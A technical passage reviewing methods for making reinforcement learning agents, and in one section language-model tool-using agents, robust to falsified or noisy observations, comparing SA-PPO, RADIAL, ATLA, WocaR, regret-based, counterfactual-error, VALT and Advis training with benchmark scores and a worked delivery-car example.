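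They also mapped which action the network chose for slightly altered versions of a single frame. The retrained agent scored better under attack, but tiny changes to the image still flipped its action, and the map looked even more fragmented than before.

Later papers cite two other methods from 2017 as examples of adversarial training on observations, but neither of the original papers reports how its trained agents cope with false observations. In *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues designed a method that can alter a simulated robot's physical parameters, its true state or its observations, but they left out the observation results for lack of space. They liken their state perturbations to sensor noise, but those perturbations move the robot itself. They also trained 15 agents of each type and reported only the one with the best learning curve, because the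 method tended to produce poor agents as well, so the results show what it can achieve on a good run.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) retrained agents on false observations. Their attack looks for an observation that makes the agent choose the action with the lowest action value, whereas earlier attacks aimed only to stop it from choosing its preferred action. They then gave the retrained agents correct observations and changed physical parameters such as the mass of a cart or the length of the pole it balances. The retrained agents earned more reward across a wide range of parameters than ordinary agents with the same number of training steps. This test provides little evidence about robustness to faulty sensors, because the agents received correct observations.

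### Why attacking the agent during training can fail

Zhang and colleagues attacked agents during training without changing anything else about PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a common algorithm that learns action probabilities directly. The resulting Hopper agents performed much worse than the ordinary agent, both with accurate observations and under attack. The ordinary agent averaged 3,168 with accurate observations and 734 under the strongest attack. Agents attacked on half of their training steps averaged 174 and 42 respectively, and those attacked on every step averaged 6 and 4.

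Atari agents did little better. They used DQN (deep Q-network), which learns action values and takes the action with the highest value. In Pong, attacking half of the training frames cut the agent's score on unperturbed observations from 21, the maximum, to 10, and the agent still lost every point when attacked.

These failures don't show that adversarial training is ineffective in general. The PPO agents trained against an attack that shows the agent the observation with the lowest estimated state value. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is the wrong target, because an observation with a low estimated value need not lead to a bad action in the true state. The earlier researchers also introduced their attacks more gently. Kos and Song, and Pattanaik and colleagues, started from agents that already knew the task. Mandlekar and colleagues raised the frequency of perturbations in stages,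 which they found necessary for training to converge.

### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues' own method leaves the agent's training observations unaltered. It rests on their bound linking lost return to shifts in the agent's action probabilities. In the PPO version, the network outputs an average action μ(s), and a fixed amount of randomness is added around it. Each update then works as follows:

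1. Run the agent on correct observations and collect the states it visits.
2. For each state s, search the perturbation set B(s) for the observation ŝ that moves the average action furthest from μ(s).
3. Square that movement, scale it by the agent's usual randomness, and add up the results over all the states.
4. Multiply the total by a chosen weight, add it to the ordinary training loss, and adjust the network to reduce the sum.

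The penalty before weighting is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s} \max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top} C^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

where C is the covariance matrix that describes the randomness. Suppose the delivery car's network chooses an acceleration with a standard deviation of 1, and asks for −3 at 9 metres and 0 at 11. The penalty for that pair is ½ × 3² = 4.5. It drops to zero if the car brakes at both distances, and also if it holds its speed at both.

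A plain gradient search can't get started in step 2 because the movement and its slope are both zero at the starting point ŝ = s. One version of the method adds random noise to the search. The other uses convex relaxation to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the movement over the whole perturbation set, and trains the network to lower that limit. The limit may be higher than any movement that actually occurs.

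Zhang and colleagues call the resulting agents SA-PPO and, for action values, SA-DQN. The SA-DQN penalty for each state is

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\ \max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here a* is the best action on the correct observation and c is a small constant. The penalty stops falling once a* leads every other action by at least c on all allowed observations.

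This formula ignores how dangerous each mistake is. In the delivery car example, suppose an adversary can only swap readings of 9 and 11 metres, and the action values are those given earlier. At 9 metres, where the car should brake, the penalty is 55 − 40 = 15. At 11 metres, where it should hold its speed, the penalty is 38 − (−150) = 188. The penalty is therefore larger for needless braking than for the mistake that causes a collision. Both penalties change point for point with the action values, so each sampled state pushes the network equally hard towards the correct action for that state. Whether the car learns to brake or hold its speed at both distances may then depend on which distance it meets more often in training.

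Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the constant in the bound behind these penalties. With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the constant should be 20,000 instead of 19,802, which leaves the bound about as weak as before. They also proved a version that replaces the largest shift in action probabilities in any state with the average shift over the states the agent visits, which matches what training minimises. However, a policy with a low average shift can still switch from braking to accelerating in a rarely visited state.

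### Building the loss from guaranteed output limits

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed RADIAL, which also relies on limits but accounts for how much worse a changed action would be. It calculates the limits with interval arithmetic. If a unit in the network computes 2x − y, with x between 0.9 and 1.1 and y between 0.4 and 0.6, its output must lie between 1.2 and 1.8. Repeating this through every layer gives a lower and an upper limit for each action value. These limits can be much wider than the real range, but they take little computation.

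The training loss mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

$$L = \kappa L_{nom} + (1-\kappa) L_{adv}$$

For DQN, the adversarial part compares the action taken, a, with every alternative y:

$$L_{adv} = \sum_y Q_{diff}(s,y)\,\max\big(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}Q_{diff}(s,y)\big)$$

Q_diff is how much worse y is than a on the correct observation, or zero if y is no worse. The bar above Q marks the upper limit and the bar below it marks the lower limit. The term is zero if the lower limit for a is well above the upper limit for y. If the limits overlap, the term grows with the overlap and with Q_diff, so swapping two almost equally good actions adds very little to it.

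With the same two readings, this weight is 188 for holding speed at 9 metres and 15 for braking at 11 metres. RADIAL would therefore push about 12 times as hard against the dangerous mistake as against the other, whereas SA-DQN pushes equally hard against both. RADIAL has this advantage only if the action values already reflect the harm of a collision. The advantage is an inference from the formula, since Oikarinen and colleagues report rewards but no separate safety cost.

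The PPO version calculates the ordinary loss as if the observation were perturbed in the worst way the limits allow. For actions that turned out better than average, it uses the lowest probability possible within those limits, and for worse actions it uses the highest.

### Scores on two games and two simulated robots

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the methods on Atari games using PGD (projected gradient descent), an attack that alters each frame in ten small gradient steps to change the agent's action. They trained the robust agents with a perturbation size of ε = 1/255 and tested them at up to five times that size. A3C is another standard algorithm that learns action probabilities.

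| Agent | BankHeist, clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 | RoadRunner, clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 43,390 | 0 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,130 | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,183 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 |
| Ordinary A3C | 1,109 | 1,103 | 115 | 34,420 | 31,040 | 350 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 1,037 | 975 | 712 | 34,825 | 31,960 | 31,545 |

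Both penalties turn a useless DQN agent into a good one at the trained ε, with little or no loss of clean performance. But the ordinary A3C agent withstands the small attack without any robust training, which Oikarinen and colleagues attribute to its network design and more random training. How much the penalties help therefore depends heavily on the baseline algorithm.

Results also depend on the choice of test. Oikarinen and colleagues devised one in which the agent takes, at every step, the worst action that the calculated limits can't rule out. In RoadRunner at ε = 1/255, SA-DQN scores 44,300 under PGD but 0 on this test, while RADIAL-DQN scores 45,770 on it. Loose limits make the test harsh, so a real attack might not do as much damage to SA-DQN, but its zero shows that a high score under PGD doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks.

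For the simulated robots, Oikarinen and colleagues used the maximal action difference (MAD) attack, which picks the allowed observation that changes the agent's action most. Walker2d is a two-legged counterpart of Hopper. These are the scores at the trained ε of 0.075:

| Agent | Hopper, clean | Hopper, MAD attack | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, MAD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 2,741 | 1,524 | 3,635 | 1,283 |
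| SA-PPO | 3,585 | 3,165 | 3,776 | 3,264 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,738 | 3,252 | 5,252 | 4,475 |

The MAD attack makes these agents look safer than they are, because a large change of action isn't always a harmful one. Zhang and colleagues also used a Robust Sarsa (RS) attack, which first learns the agent's action values and then looks for the observation that leads to the worst action. On Hopper, the two versions of SA-PPO scored above 3,500 with accurate observations but averaged only 1,224 and 1,403 against their strongest attack, compared with 734 for an ordinary agent. On Walker2d, with ε = 0.05, the SA-PPO agents averaged 2,076 and 2,468 and the ordinary one 914. The penalty helps, but the Hopper agents still lose well over half of their return under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues did not run the RS attack on their robots.

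### Stronger attacks and combined methods

Attacks have improved faster than these penalties. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) tests ordinary PPO agents against six attacks. In one task, an agent that averages 3,081 with accurate observations falls to 1,763 under MAD, 756 under RS and 79 under SA-RL, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. If RS had been the strongest attack tested, the agent's worst reported score would have been almost ten times as high, so the figures from 2020 are best read as upper limits on robustness.

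*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) found that a smoothness penalty alone did not improve performance against strong attacks. Its experiments build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, so they don't directly contradict the PPO results. But they suggest that Zhang and colleagues' gains depend on the learning algorithm and the attack.

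Smoothness penalties are still used, mainly as components of other methods. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) divides the field into regularisation-based methods, such as SA-PPO and RADIAL, and attack-driven methods, which generate training data under an adversary. Andam and colleagues note that adding the SA penalty to other methods of either kind consistently improves robustness. They offer an explanation for the regularisation-based methods. When they bound the loss of return using RADIAL's objective, the SA penalty appears as an extra term, so minimising RADIAL's part alone leaves some of the possible loss uncontrolled.

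They also replace the fixed penalty weight with one that adjusts during training. The designer sets a minimum worst-case return, and the weight rises while the agent falls short of it and drops when the agent exceeds it. This removes a long search for a good weight. Because the minimum applies to return, a designer who wanted to cap collisions would have to write a separate constraint.

The perturbation sizes used in tests have hardly changed. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library and benchmark, still sets ε to 0.075 for Hopper and 0.05 for Walker2d. For a car-racing task with camera images, it allows 8/255, eight times the usual Atari setting. One of its methods trains against a learned adversary and also uses the SA penalty.

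### Language-model agents with unreliable tools

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies similar training to language-model agents, which answer a user's requests by calling software tools such as a flight-booking system. Its method, NoisyAgent, trains them by reinforcement learning on flawed instructions and flawed tool results. The simulated users may be ambiguous, contradict themselves or add irrelevant details. The tools may return errors, cut their output short, give misleading information or surround the answer with unnecessary text. A flawed tool result counts as an observation perturbation if the underlying database is unchanged. The researchers keep the user's real goal the same so that the reward remains meaningful.

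Each task runs 64 times in parallel, and at most half of the runs contain noise. The algorithm scores each run against others of the same kind, so a noisy run doesn't count as a failure just because its conditions were harder. Training begins without noise. The method makes the noise more frequent and more severe only when the success rate on noisy runs is within five percentage points of the rate on clean ones.

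Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Their fairest comparison is with GSPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm on which NoisyAgent is based. The scores below are average success rates in per cent over four attempts:

| Model and task | GSPO, clean | NoisyAgent, clean | GSPO, noisy | NoisyAgent, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, retail | 46.5 | 47.6 | 31.8 | 36.4 |
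| 8B, food delivery | 21.3 | 22.3 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| 32B, retail | 58.6 | 60.3 | 37.7 | 43.2 |
| 32B, food delivery | 27.3 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 28.8 |

The gains are several times larger with noise than without it. In retail, though, NoisyAgent recovers only about a third of the performance that an ordinarily trained agent loses to noise. The noisy benchmark shares several authors with NoisyAgent and divides noise into the same two types, user and tool. Its tasks are new to the agent, but the test provides little evidence of how the agent handles unfamiliar kinds of error.

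On food delivery with the 8B model, adding noise to every training run, instead of mixing clean and noisy runs, cut the success rate under noise from 21.5 to 13.25 per cent. Training without noise gave 16 per cent. The clean score fell to 14.75, barely above the untrained model's 13.75. Keeping the mixture but fixing the noise at one level lowered the success rate under noise by only 1.5 points. The mixture therefore mattered far more than the gradual schedule, which is consistent with the poor results Zhang and colleagues got from constant attacks.

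The main experiments measure whether the agent completed the task and do not count harmful actions, such as refunding the wrong order or booking twice after a false error message. In noisy retail tasks, the NoisyAgent model made 11.4 tool calls per episode, compared with 13.7 for GSPO, and wrote about twice as much text. Chen and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency, but the missing calls could have been either pointless repeats or checks that would have caught a misleading result.

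### How far the gains carry over

Robustness often extends to perturbations of the same kind that are somewhat larger than those used in training, as it did in Pong, but not reliably. At five times the trained ε, SA-DQN keeps nearly all of its BankHeist score but loses more than 90 per cent of its RoadRunner score. The choice of attack can also matter at the same ε. On Hopper, the convex-relaxation version of SA-PPO averages 3,443 under MAD and 1,236 under RS.

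The scores under random noise are the most relevant to worn sensors, and they show little damage for robust training to repair. On Walker2d, random changes within the permitted range lower the ordinary PPO agent's average score only from 4,620 to 4,480, and the convex-relaxation SA-PPO agent scores 4,475 under the same noise. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure with 376 measurements, the ordinary agent does slightly better with noise than without it. Robust training might be more useful against larger errors or frozen readings, but these experiments did not include them. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that their method does not address changed environmental conditions and that words like "robustness" can mislead non-experts. Natural changes to images, such as blur or a shift in brightness, therefore need separate tests.

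The effect on clean performance varies by task. On Humanoid, SA-PPO raises the clean average from 5,271 to as much as 6,624, perhaps because the penalty stabilizes learning on a difficult task. On HalfCheetah, another running robot, RADIAL lowers it from 5,566 to 4,724 and SA-PPO to 4,175. The ordinary agent remains ahead there under a MAD attack of 0.075, but at 0.15 it falls to 1,484, compared with 4,009 for RADIAL. If every episode were either clean or attacked at 0.15, RADIAL would score higher on average only if more than a quarter of the episodes were attacked. In Jumper, a game with randomly generated levels, RADIAL lowers the clean score from 8.7 to 6.6 on the training levels and from 4.2 to 3.9 on new levels.

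### Why return cannot reveal caution

None of these scores shows whether an agent became more cautious or more reckless. In Hopper, the robot earns reward for moving forward until it falls, so one that hops slowly for a long time can score the same as one that hops fast and soon falls. Telling them apart requires the number of falls and the length of each episode.

Measurements of action size are also inconclusive, and they don't support a general drift towards extreme actions. Mandlekar and colleagues measured the average squared size of the control commands in agents trained with altered dynamics. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training reduced it from 15.2 to 8.7 for a walking robot and from 1.41 to 0.015 for a balanced pole, but raised it from 2.2 to 4.6 for Hopper. These figures cover only selected agents, and the training altered the dynamics rather than the observations,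 which are what a faulty sensor would affect.

The Atari game Freeway, which Zhang and colleagues used, illustrates the ambiguity. The player guides a chicken across a busy road, earning a point for each crossing and getting knocked back by any car that hits the chicken. An ordinary DQN agent averages 34 crossings. The convex-relaxation SA-DQN agent averages 30, both with accurate observations and under attack, and no permitted alteration of its observations can change any of the actions it took in the test games. It may make four fewer crossings because it waits longer for a gap in the traffic or because it walks into more cars. Telling these apart would require a count of the collisions, since the reward only counts crossings.

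## Benchmark results for training against a learned adversary or worst-case values

A smoothness penalty keeps the agent's action steady when a reading is slightly wrong, but it doesn't directly affect which situations the agent gets into. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares two routes home. Both avoid the rocks along the way when the observations are correct, but one passes right next to a bomb. A very small deviation on that route is fatal, so the agent is in danger even if false readings barely change its actions. To prefer the safer route, an agent has to learn what a false reading could lead to many steps later. Researchers have tried to teach this by training the agent against an opponent that also learns, or by estimating the worst outcomes from the agent's own experience.

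### Training the agent and an adversary in turn

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* introduced alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). As long as the agent's policy stays fixed, finding the most harmful false observations is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so a second network can learn to do it by trial and error. Each round has two halves:

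1. Freeze the agent and train the adversary. The adversary receives the true state and proposes a change to each measurement, and the program clips any change larger than ε. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the adversary's reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the agent on the false observations that the adversary produces.

Both networks learn with PPO and take turns updating. With the delivery car, the adversary might first learn that adding 2 metres to the distance reading near an obstacle causes collisions. The car then learns to brake 2 metres sooner. The adversary may then subtract 2 metres on an open road, making the car stop unnecessarily. The car then has to learn a policy that handles both perturbations.

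Earlier attacks choose the false reading that most harms the agent's next action. A learned adversary can choose one that does slightly less harm now but leads the agent to a state where the next false reading does more. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, previously the strongest, ordinary PPO agents almost stopped moving, with average rewards of 489 on HalfCheetah and 268 on Ant, a four-legged robot. Under the learned adversary, they ran backwards, and their average rewards fell to −660 on HalfCheetah and −872 on Ant.

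In the grid world where an adversary reports neighbouring cells, the agent stored an exact value for every cell and still failed, which confirmed that such failures don't require a faulty neural network. The researchers then fixed the adversary's rule and used a planning program to solve the resulting POMDP. This produced a small controller that remembers part of its history, and it earned almost the full reward. For larger tasks, they gave the agent an LSTM, a type of network with memory.

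With the LSTM and the SA smoothness penalty, ATLA raised the worst score under six types of attack from −660 to 4,806 on HalfCheetah, from −872 to 3,765 on Ant, from 636 to 1,772 on Hopper and from 1,086 to 3,239 on Walker2d. To reduce the effect of chance, the researchers trained 21 agents of each type and reported the one with median robustness. The adversary accounts for only part of the improvement. On Ant, ATLA scored 33 with a simple network and 716 with an LSTM, and adding the smoothness penalty raised the score to 3,765. SA-PPO, which uses the penalty without an adversary or an LSTM, reached 2,511. On Hopper, the penalty alone helped less and did not match ATLA at any strength.

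Training against a learned adversary takes more simulation. In the comparison in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, ATLA agents used 10 million simulator steps on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, twice as many as ordinary PPO. The adversary's task also gets harder as the number of measurements grows. On Ant it must choose 111 numbers at every step, while the agent chooses 8. PA-ATLA, a later variant, avoids this by having its adversary, PA-AD, choose a harmful action, which takes only 8 numbers. A gradient calculation then searches for a permitted observation that pushes the agent towards that action.

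ATLA trains the agent for worst-case observations, because the adversary has access to the true state. Whether this encourages risk depends on the rewards. With the delivery car's action values, the adversary gains 188 points by hiding a 9-metre gap and 15 by causing needless braking at 11 metres. This gives the adversary a stronger incentive to hide obstacles and the car a stronger incentive to brake early. On the blocked road, where obstacles are rare and the penalty is modest, the agent's best response to the same kind of adversary is to go every time. Both predictions are inferences, because the ATLA experiments measured return and did not count falls.

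### Worst-case values without an opponent

Liang and colleagues wanted the same foresight without the cost of a second learner. Their method, WocaR, trains an extra network to estimate the return the agent would get if an attacker did its worst at every later step. For each recorded step, with reward r and next state s′, the network learns to predict

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{adv}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', a')$$

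Here $\underline{Q}$ is the worst-case action value, and $A_{adv}(s')$ contains every action that some permitted false reading could make the agent take in $s'$. WocaR finds this set with the same kind of output limits that RADIAL uses. Because the limits are loose, the set may include actions that no attacker could cause, which can make the estimate lower than the true worst case. The calculation needs only recorded steps and the current policy, so it requires no extra time in the simulator.

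Suppose holding speed at 11 metres takes the delivery car to 9 metres, where it brakes. With γ = 0.9, the action value of 55 includes 0.9 × 38 = 34.2 for everything after the first step. But a false reading of 11 at the 9-metre gap would make the car hold its speed and crash. The worst-case estimate therefore replaces 34.2 with 0.9 × (−150) = −135, and the value of holding speed at 11 metres drops to about −114. Braking at 11 metres is now far better, so the car learns to slow down one step earlier.

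But the estimate changes with the policy. Once the car brakes on a reading of 11, no permitted reading can make it hold speed at 9 metres, and the worst-case value of holding speed at 11 returns to 55. On its own, this part of the method could make the car switch back and forth between the two policies. This is an inference from the formula, and other terms in the full method may prevent the switching.

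One of them is a smoothness penalty weighted in each state by the gap between that state's best and worst action values. In Pong, the weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when it is far away. If the delivery car can only brake or hold speed, the weight is 188 at 9 metres and 15 at 11 metres. The penalty is therefore strongest where a mistake would lose the most value, but like the SA penalty, it rewards consistency whether or not the consistent action is safe.

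On Atari games, WocaR outperforms SA-DQN and RADIAL mainly under the strongest attacks. In BankHeist with ε = 3/255, WocaR averaged 1,214 under the PGD gradient attack, compared with 1,176 for both SA-DQN and RADIAL. Under the stronger PA-AD attack, it averaged 754, compared with 489 for SA-DQN and 508 for RADIAL. WocaR needed about half as many training steps as ATLA on three of the four robots and three quarters as many on the fourth, Ant.

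Liang and colleagues also looked at how their agents moved. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA agent hopped on one leg, which they suspect was a way to beat one particular attacker, while the WocaR agent lowered its body. The lower posture suggests caution and fits the prediction that an agent will learn to avoid states where one false reading is disastrous. But they observed only selected agents and did not count falls.

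### Training to minimise regret

In Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024), in *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, the objective is a difference between two returns. Regret is the return the agent would get if its observations were true, minus the return it gets when an adversary alters them. Minimising the largest possible regret would require a search over every adversary, so Belaire and colleagues add up a simpler quantity at each step:

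$$\delta(\hat{s},a) = R(\hat{s},a) - \min_{s \in B(\hat{s})} R(s,a) + \gamma E\big[\min_{a'} \delta(\hat{s}',a')\big]$$

The first two terms compare the reward for action a when the observation ŝ is correct with the reward in the worst true state compatible with ŝ. The last term adds the regret of later steps. The researchers expect a driving agent trained this way to leave other vehicles enough room to allow for errors in its distance readings.

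This is close to the worst case over states, and it should make the agent more cautious. On the blocked road, if the reading is "clear", going has a regret of 10 − (−100) = 110 and stopping has none. If the reading is "blocked", both actions have zero regret because the observation already describes the worst compatible state. Regret can therefore discourage an agent from trusting a favourable reading, but it never gives the agent a reason to ignore a warning.

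Minimising regret also gives the agent no reason to obey the warning. An action that causes a crash in every compatible state has zero regret, because the agent loses nothing by being misled. Another part of the objective must therefore penalise the crash. Belaire and colleagues combine regret with ordinary value for a different reason, because minimising regret alone can lower performance on accurate observations. One version trains an agent to choose between the action with the highest value and the action with the lowest regret, using a weight that sets the trade-off between value and caution.

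A small highway-driving test illustrates why the frequency of successful attacks is a poor measure of harm. An attacker altered the observations at six to eight chosen moments. It changed RADIAL's action on only 5 per cent of attempts, yet RADIAL's score fell from about 22 to 4.2. It changed the action of one regret-trained agent on 60 per cent of attempts, but that agent still scored 20.1. The agent may have kept enough distance for a wrong action to do little damage, but the score can't confirm this because it combines progress and collisions.

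### Adversarial counterfactual error

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, which shares two authors with the work on regret, replaces the single worst state with a belief over all the possible true states. It argues that smoothness penalties make successful attacks rarer but no less damaging. Maximin methods, which maximise the smallest possible reward, are said to withstand attacks but perform too poorly when there are none. The paper sees a similar problem in game-theoretic methods, because they assume that an adversary is always present.

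Adversarial counterfactual error (ACoE) is V(ŝ) − U(b), where V is the return the agent expects if the observation ŝ is true and nobody is attacking, and U is the return it expects under attack, given a belief b about the true state. Calculating U requires a model of the environment, so the method minimises a sum of differences in reward instead:

$$\delta(\hat{s}) = R(\hat{s},a) - \sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a) + \gamma E\big[\delta(\hat{s}')\big]$$

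where a is the agent's action. The gap between this sum and the true error is at most γKΞ/(1 − γ). K is the highest value of any state, and Ξ limits how far the attack changes the probabilities of the next observation. With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the limit is 9,900 × Ξ, so the sum is certain to be within one point of the true error only if Ξ is about 0.0001 or less. The usefulness of the method therefore has to come from experiments.

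The belief depends on which false readings would be worth an attacker's effort. In the simpler version, A2B, a nearby state gets more weight the more the agent's action probabilities there differ from its probabilities on ŝ. The other version, A3B, compares ŝ with the best attack available in each candidate state:

$$b(s) \propto e^{z(s)}, \qquad z(s) = \frac{KL\big(\pi(\hat{s})\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}{KL\big(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s)\big)}$$

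Here ν(s) is the most disruptive observation that a 50-step gradient search can find for state s, and KL measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities. The score is close to 1 if ŝ would disrupt the agent in s almost as much as ν(s), and close to 0 if an attacker in s had a much better option, because the attacker would have used it. No state can get more than e (about 2.7) times the weight of another, so A3B is much milder than a rule that puts all its weight on the worst state.

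For each action the agent takes during training, the method estimates the usual advantage (how much better than average the action turned out) and the error δ. It then subtracts λδ from the advantage and updates the policy with PPO. The weight λ sets the balance between robustness and ordinary performance.

These beliefs leave out how often each state occurs, which can matter a lot when hazards are rare. In the blocked-road example, suppose the agent nearly always obeys its sensor and an adversary could show either reading. After a reading of "clear", A3B gives the blocked road a score of 1 and the clear road a score of 0. The agent's belief that the road is blocked becomes e/(1 + e), or 73 per cent, although obstacles block only 5 per cent of trips. After a reading of "blocked", the same calculation gives a 73 per cent belief that the road is clear.

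In this one-step problem, the agent ends up maximising a mixture:

$$(1-\lambda)\,R(\hat{s},a) + \lambda \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

With the crash penalty of 100, any λ between about 0.14 and 1 makes the agent stop on both readings. With a penalty of 20 and λ above about 0.87, it stops when the reading is "clear" and goes when it is "blocked". This makes sense against an adversary that always lies, but with an accurate sensor the agent would crash into every obstacle. Unlike regret, counterfactual error can therefore make the agent either more cautious or more dangerous. These results are inferred from the formulas, and the blocked road is an unfavourable case for those formulas. When ε is small and the measurements vary continuously, the states near a reading are usually about equally common, so leaving out their frequencies matters less.

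The evidence that maximin training is too cautious is mixed. Without any attack, CARRL, a strict maximin method, averages 13 points in Pong and 18.5 crossings in Freeway, compared with 21 and 33.2 for A3B. But WocaR, which the researchers also describe as a worst-case method, matches A3B in Pong and in a task where a car merges into traffic. On the highway, WocaR scores 21.5 without attacks, while A3B scores 23.8. "Too cautious" here means a low return on accurate observations, so a driver who leaves a larger gap might look too cautious even if the extra room prevents collisions.

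A3B's advantage also depends on the attack. On Hopper, it scores 3,766 with accurate observations. Under the MAD attack with ε = 0.15, it scores 3,370 and WocaR scores 1,510. Under PA-AD, which plans ahead, A3B scores 2,580 and WocaR 2,387, so A3B's lead shrinks from 1,860 points to 193. In the highway task under PGD, A3B averages 22.6 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so some episodes could be very bad even if the average is good.

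### Learning from old experience

ATLA has to collect new data whenever the agent's or the adversary's network changes. VALT (virtual alternative training), from *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, avoids this by using the agent's action values to work out what the adversary would do. The adversary gains whatever reward the agent loses, so one set of values is enough for both, and the base algorithm, SAC, can keep reusing old experience.

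The researchers illustrate their aim with two bridges across a valley. A short, narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather, while a longer and wider one is safer in fog. Their adversary does not always show the worst observation. In the version called VALT-SOFT, the probability of showing ŝ in state s is

$$\nu(\hat{s}|s) \propto p(\hat{s}|s)\, e^{-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha}$$

where p is uniform over the permitted observations, V(s, ŝ) is the agent's expected return if it acts on ŝ, and α controls how selective the adversary is. Suppose that the delivery car is at 9 metres and that the only permitted readings are 9, which leads to a value of 38, and 11, which leads to −150. The adversary shows the reading of 11 about 55 per cent of the time if α is 1,000 and 98 per cent if α is 50. Noise training and fully adversarial training are the two ends of this scale. VALT-EPS, the other version,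 shows the worst observation with a fixed probability and a random one otherwise.

Too much adversarial data can spoil training. A 50:50 mixture of experience with correct and false observations generally worked well. On HalfCheetah the researchers used only experience with false observations, but on Ant this ruined the training of VALT-SOFT, which they attribute to excessive pessimism. Chen and colleagues, working with language-model agents, also got their best results from a mixture.

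VALT needed only 0.5 to 3 million simulator steps, depending on the robot. The researchers tested each agent under eight types of perturbation, with ε = 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant, and reported results for the agent with the median seed. On HalfCheetah, ordinary SAC scored 10,985 with accurate observations but −51 under its worst attack, whereas VALT-EPS scored 6,027 with accurate observations and 4,647 under its worst attack. On Hopper, ordinary SAC kept 2,979 of its 3,199 points under the worst attack, which left little room for improvement.

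Other methods beat VALT on Walker2d and Ant. SAC with a plain smoothness penalty had the best worst-case score on Walker2d, at 5,180, compared with 4,981 and 3,442 for the two versions of VALT. On Ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty and an LSTM scored 3,196, ahead of 2,757 for VALT-SOFT, but it used more than three times as many simulator steps. Scores also varied widely between episodes on both robots.

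VALT uses a softened worst case over observations, so it should favour the wide bridge if a fall loses a lot of reward. If obstacles are rare and the penalty is small, it could still train an agent to ignore its sensor. The experiments report only returns, so they do not show which of these happens.

### The newest method and a harder test

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) introduces Advis, which estimates worst-case returns by reweighting episodes the agent has already completed. It uses RADIAL's limits to find how far false readings could lower the probability of each good action and raise that of each bad one. Each step's weight is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and the episode's weight is the product of these ratios.

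For example, suppose false readings could cut the probability of each good action from 0.8 to 0.6 and raise that of a bad one from 0.2 to 0.4. An episode with three good actions and a return of 100 gets a weight of 0.75³, or 0.42. An episode with two good actions, a bad one and a return of −100 gets 0.75² × 2, or 1.13. The plain average return is 0, but the weighted estimate is (42 − 113)/2, or about −35. The agent is then trained to raise this estimate or to bring it closer to the ordinary return. Over long episodes the weights can approach zero or become extremely large, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode and increases ε gradually.

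Advis also prepares the agent for the worst case over observations, but its estimate can't include a disaster that never happened in the recorded episodes. If the delivery car never came near an obstacle during training, the estimate can't reflect what happens when the car misjudges one, whatever weights are chosen. The amount of caution the agent learns may therefore depend on how many accidents it had during training.

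The same researchers tested Advis and five other methods, training 2,328 attackers for each agent, where earlier studies had used between 30 and about 200. They trained this many because learned attackers have settings of their own, such as the learning rate, and the settings that work best against one agent often fail against another. Every method had 2 million training steps, the same small network and the same values of ε. "Worst" in the table is the lowest return under any attacker.

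| Method | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, worst | Hopper, clean | Hopper, worst | Walker2d, clean | Walker2d, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 | 4,028 | 3,487 | 859 | 3,114 | 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 | −89 | 3,317 | 596 | 6,403 | 185 |
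| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

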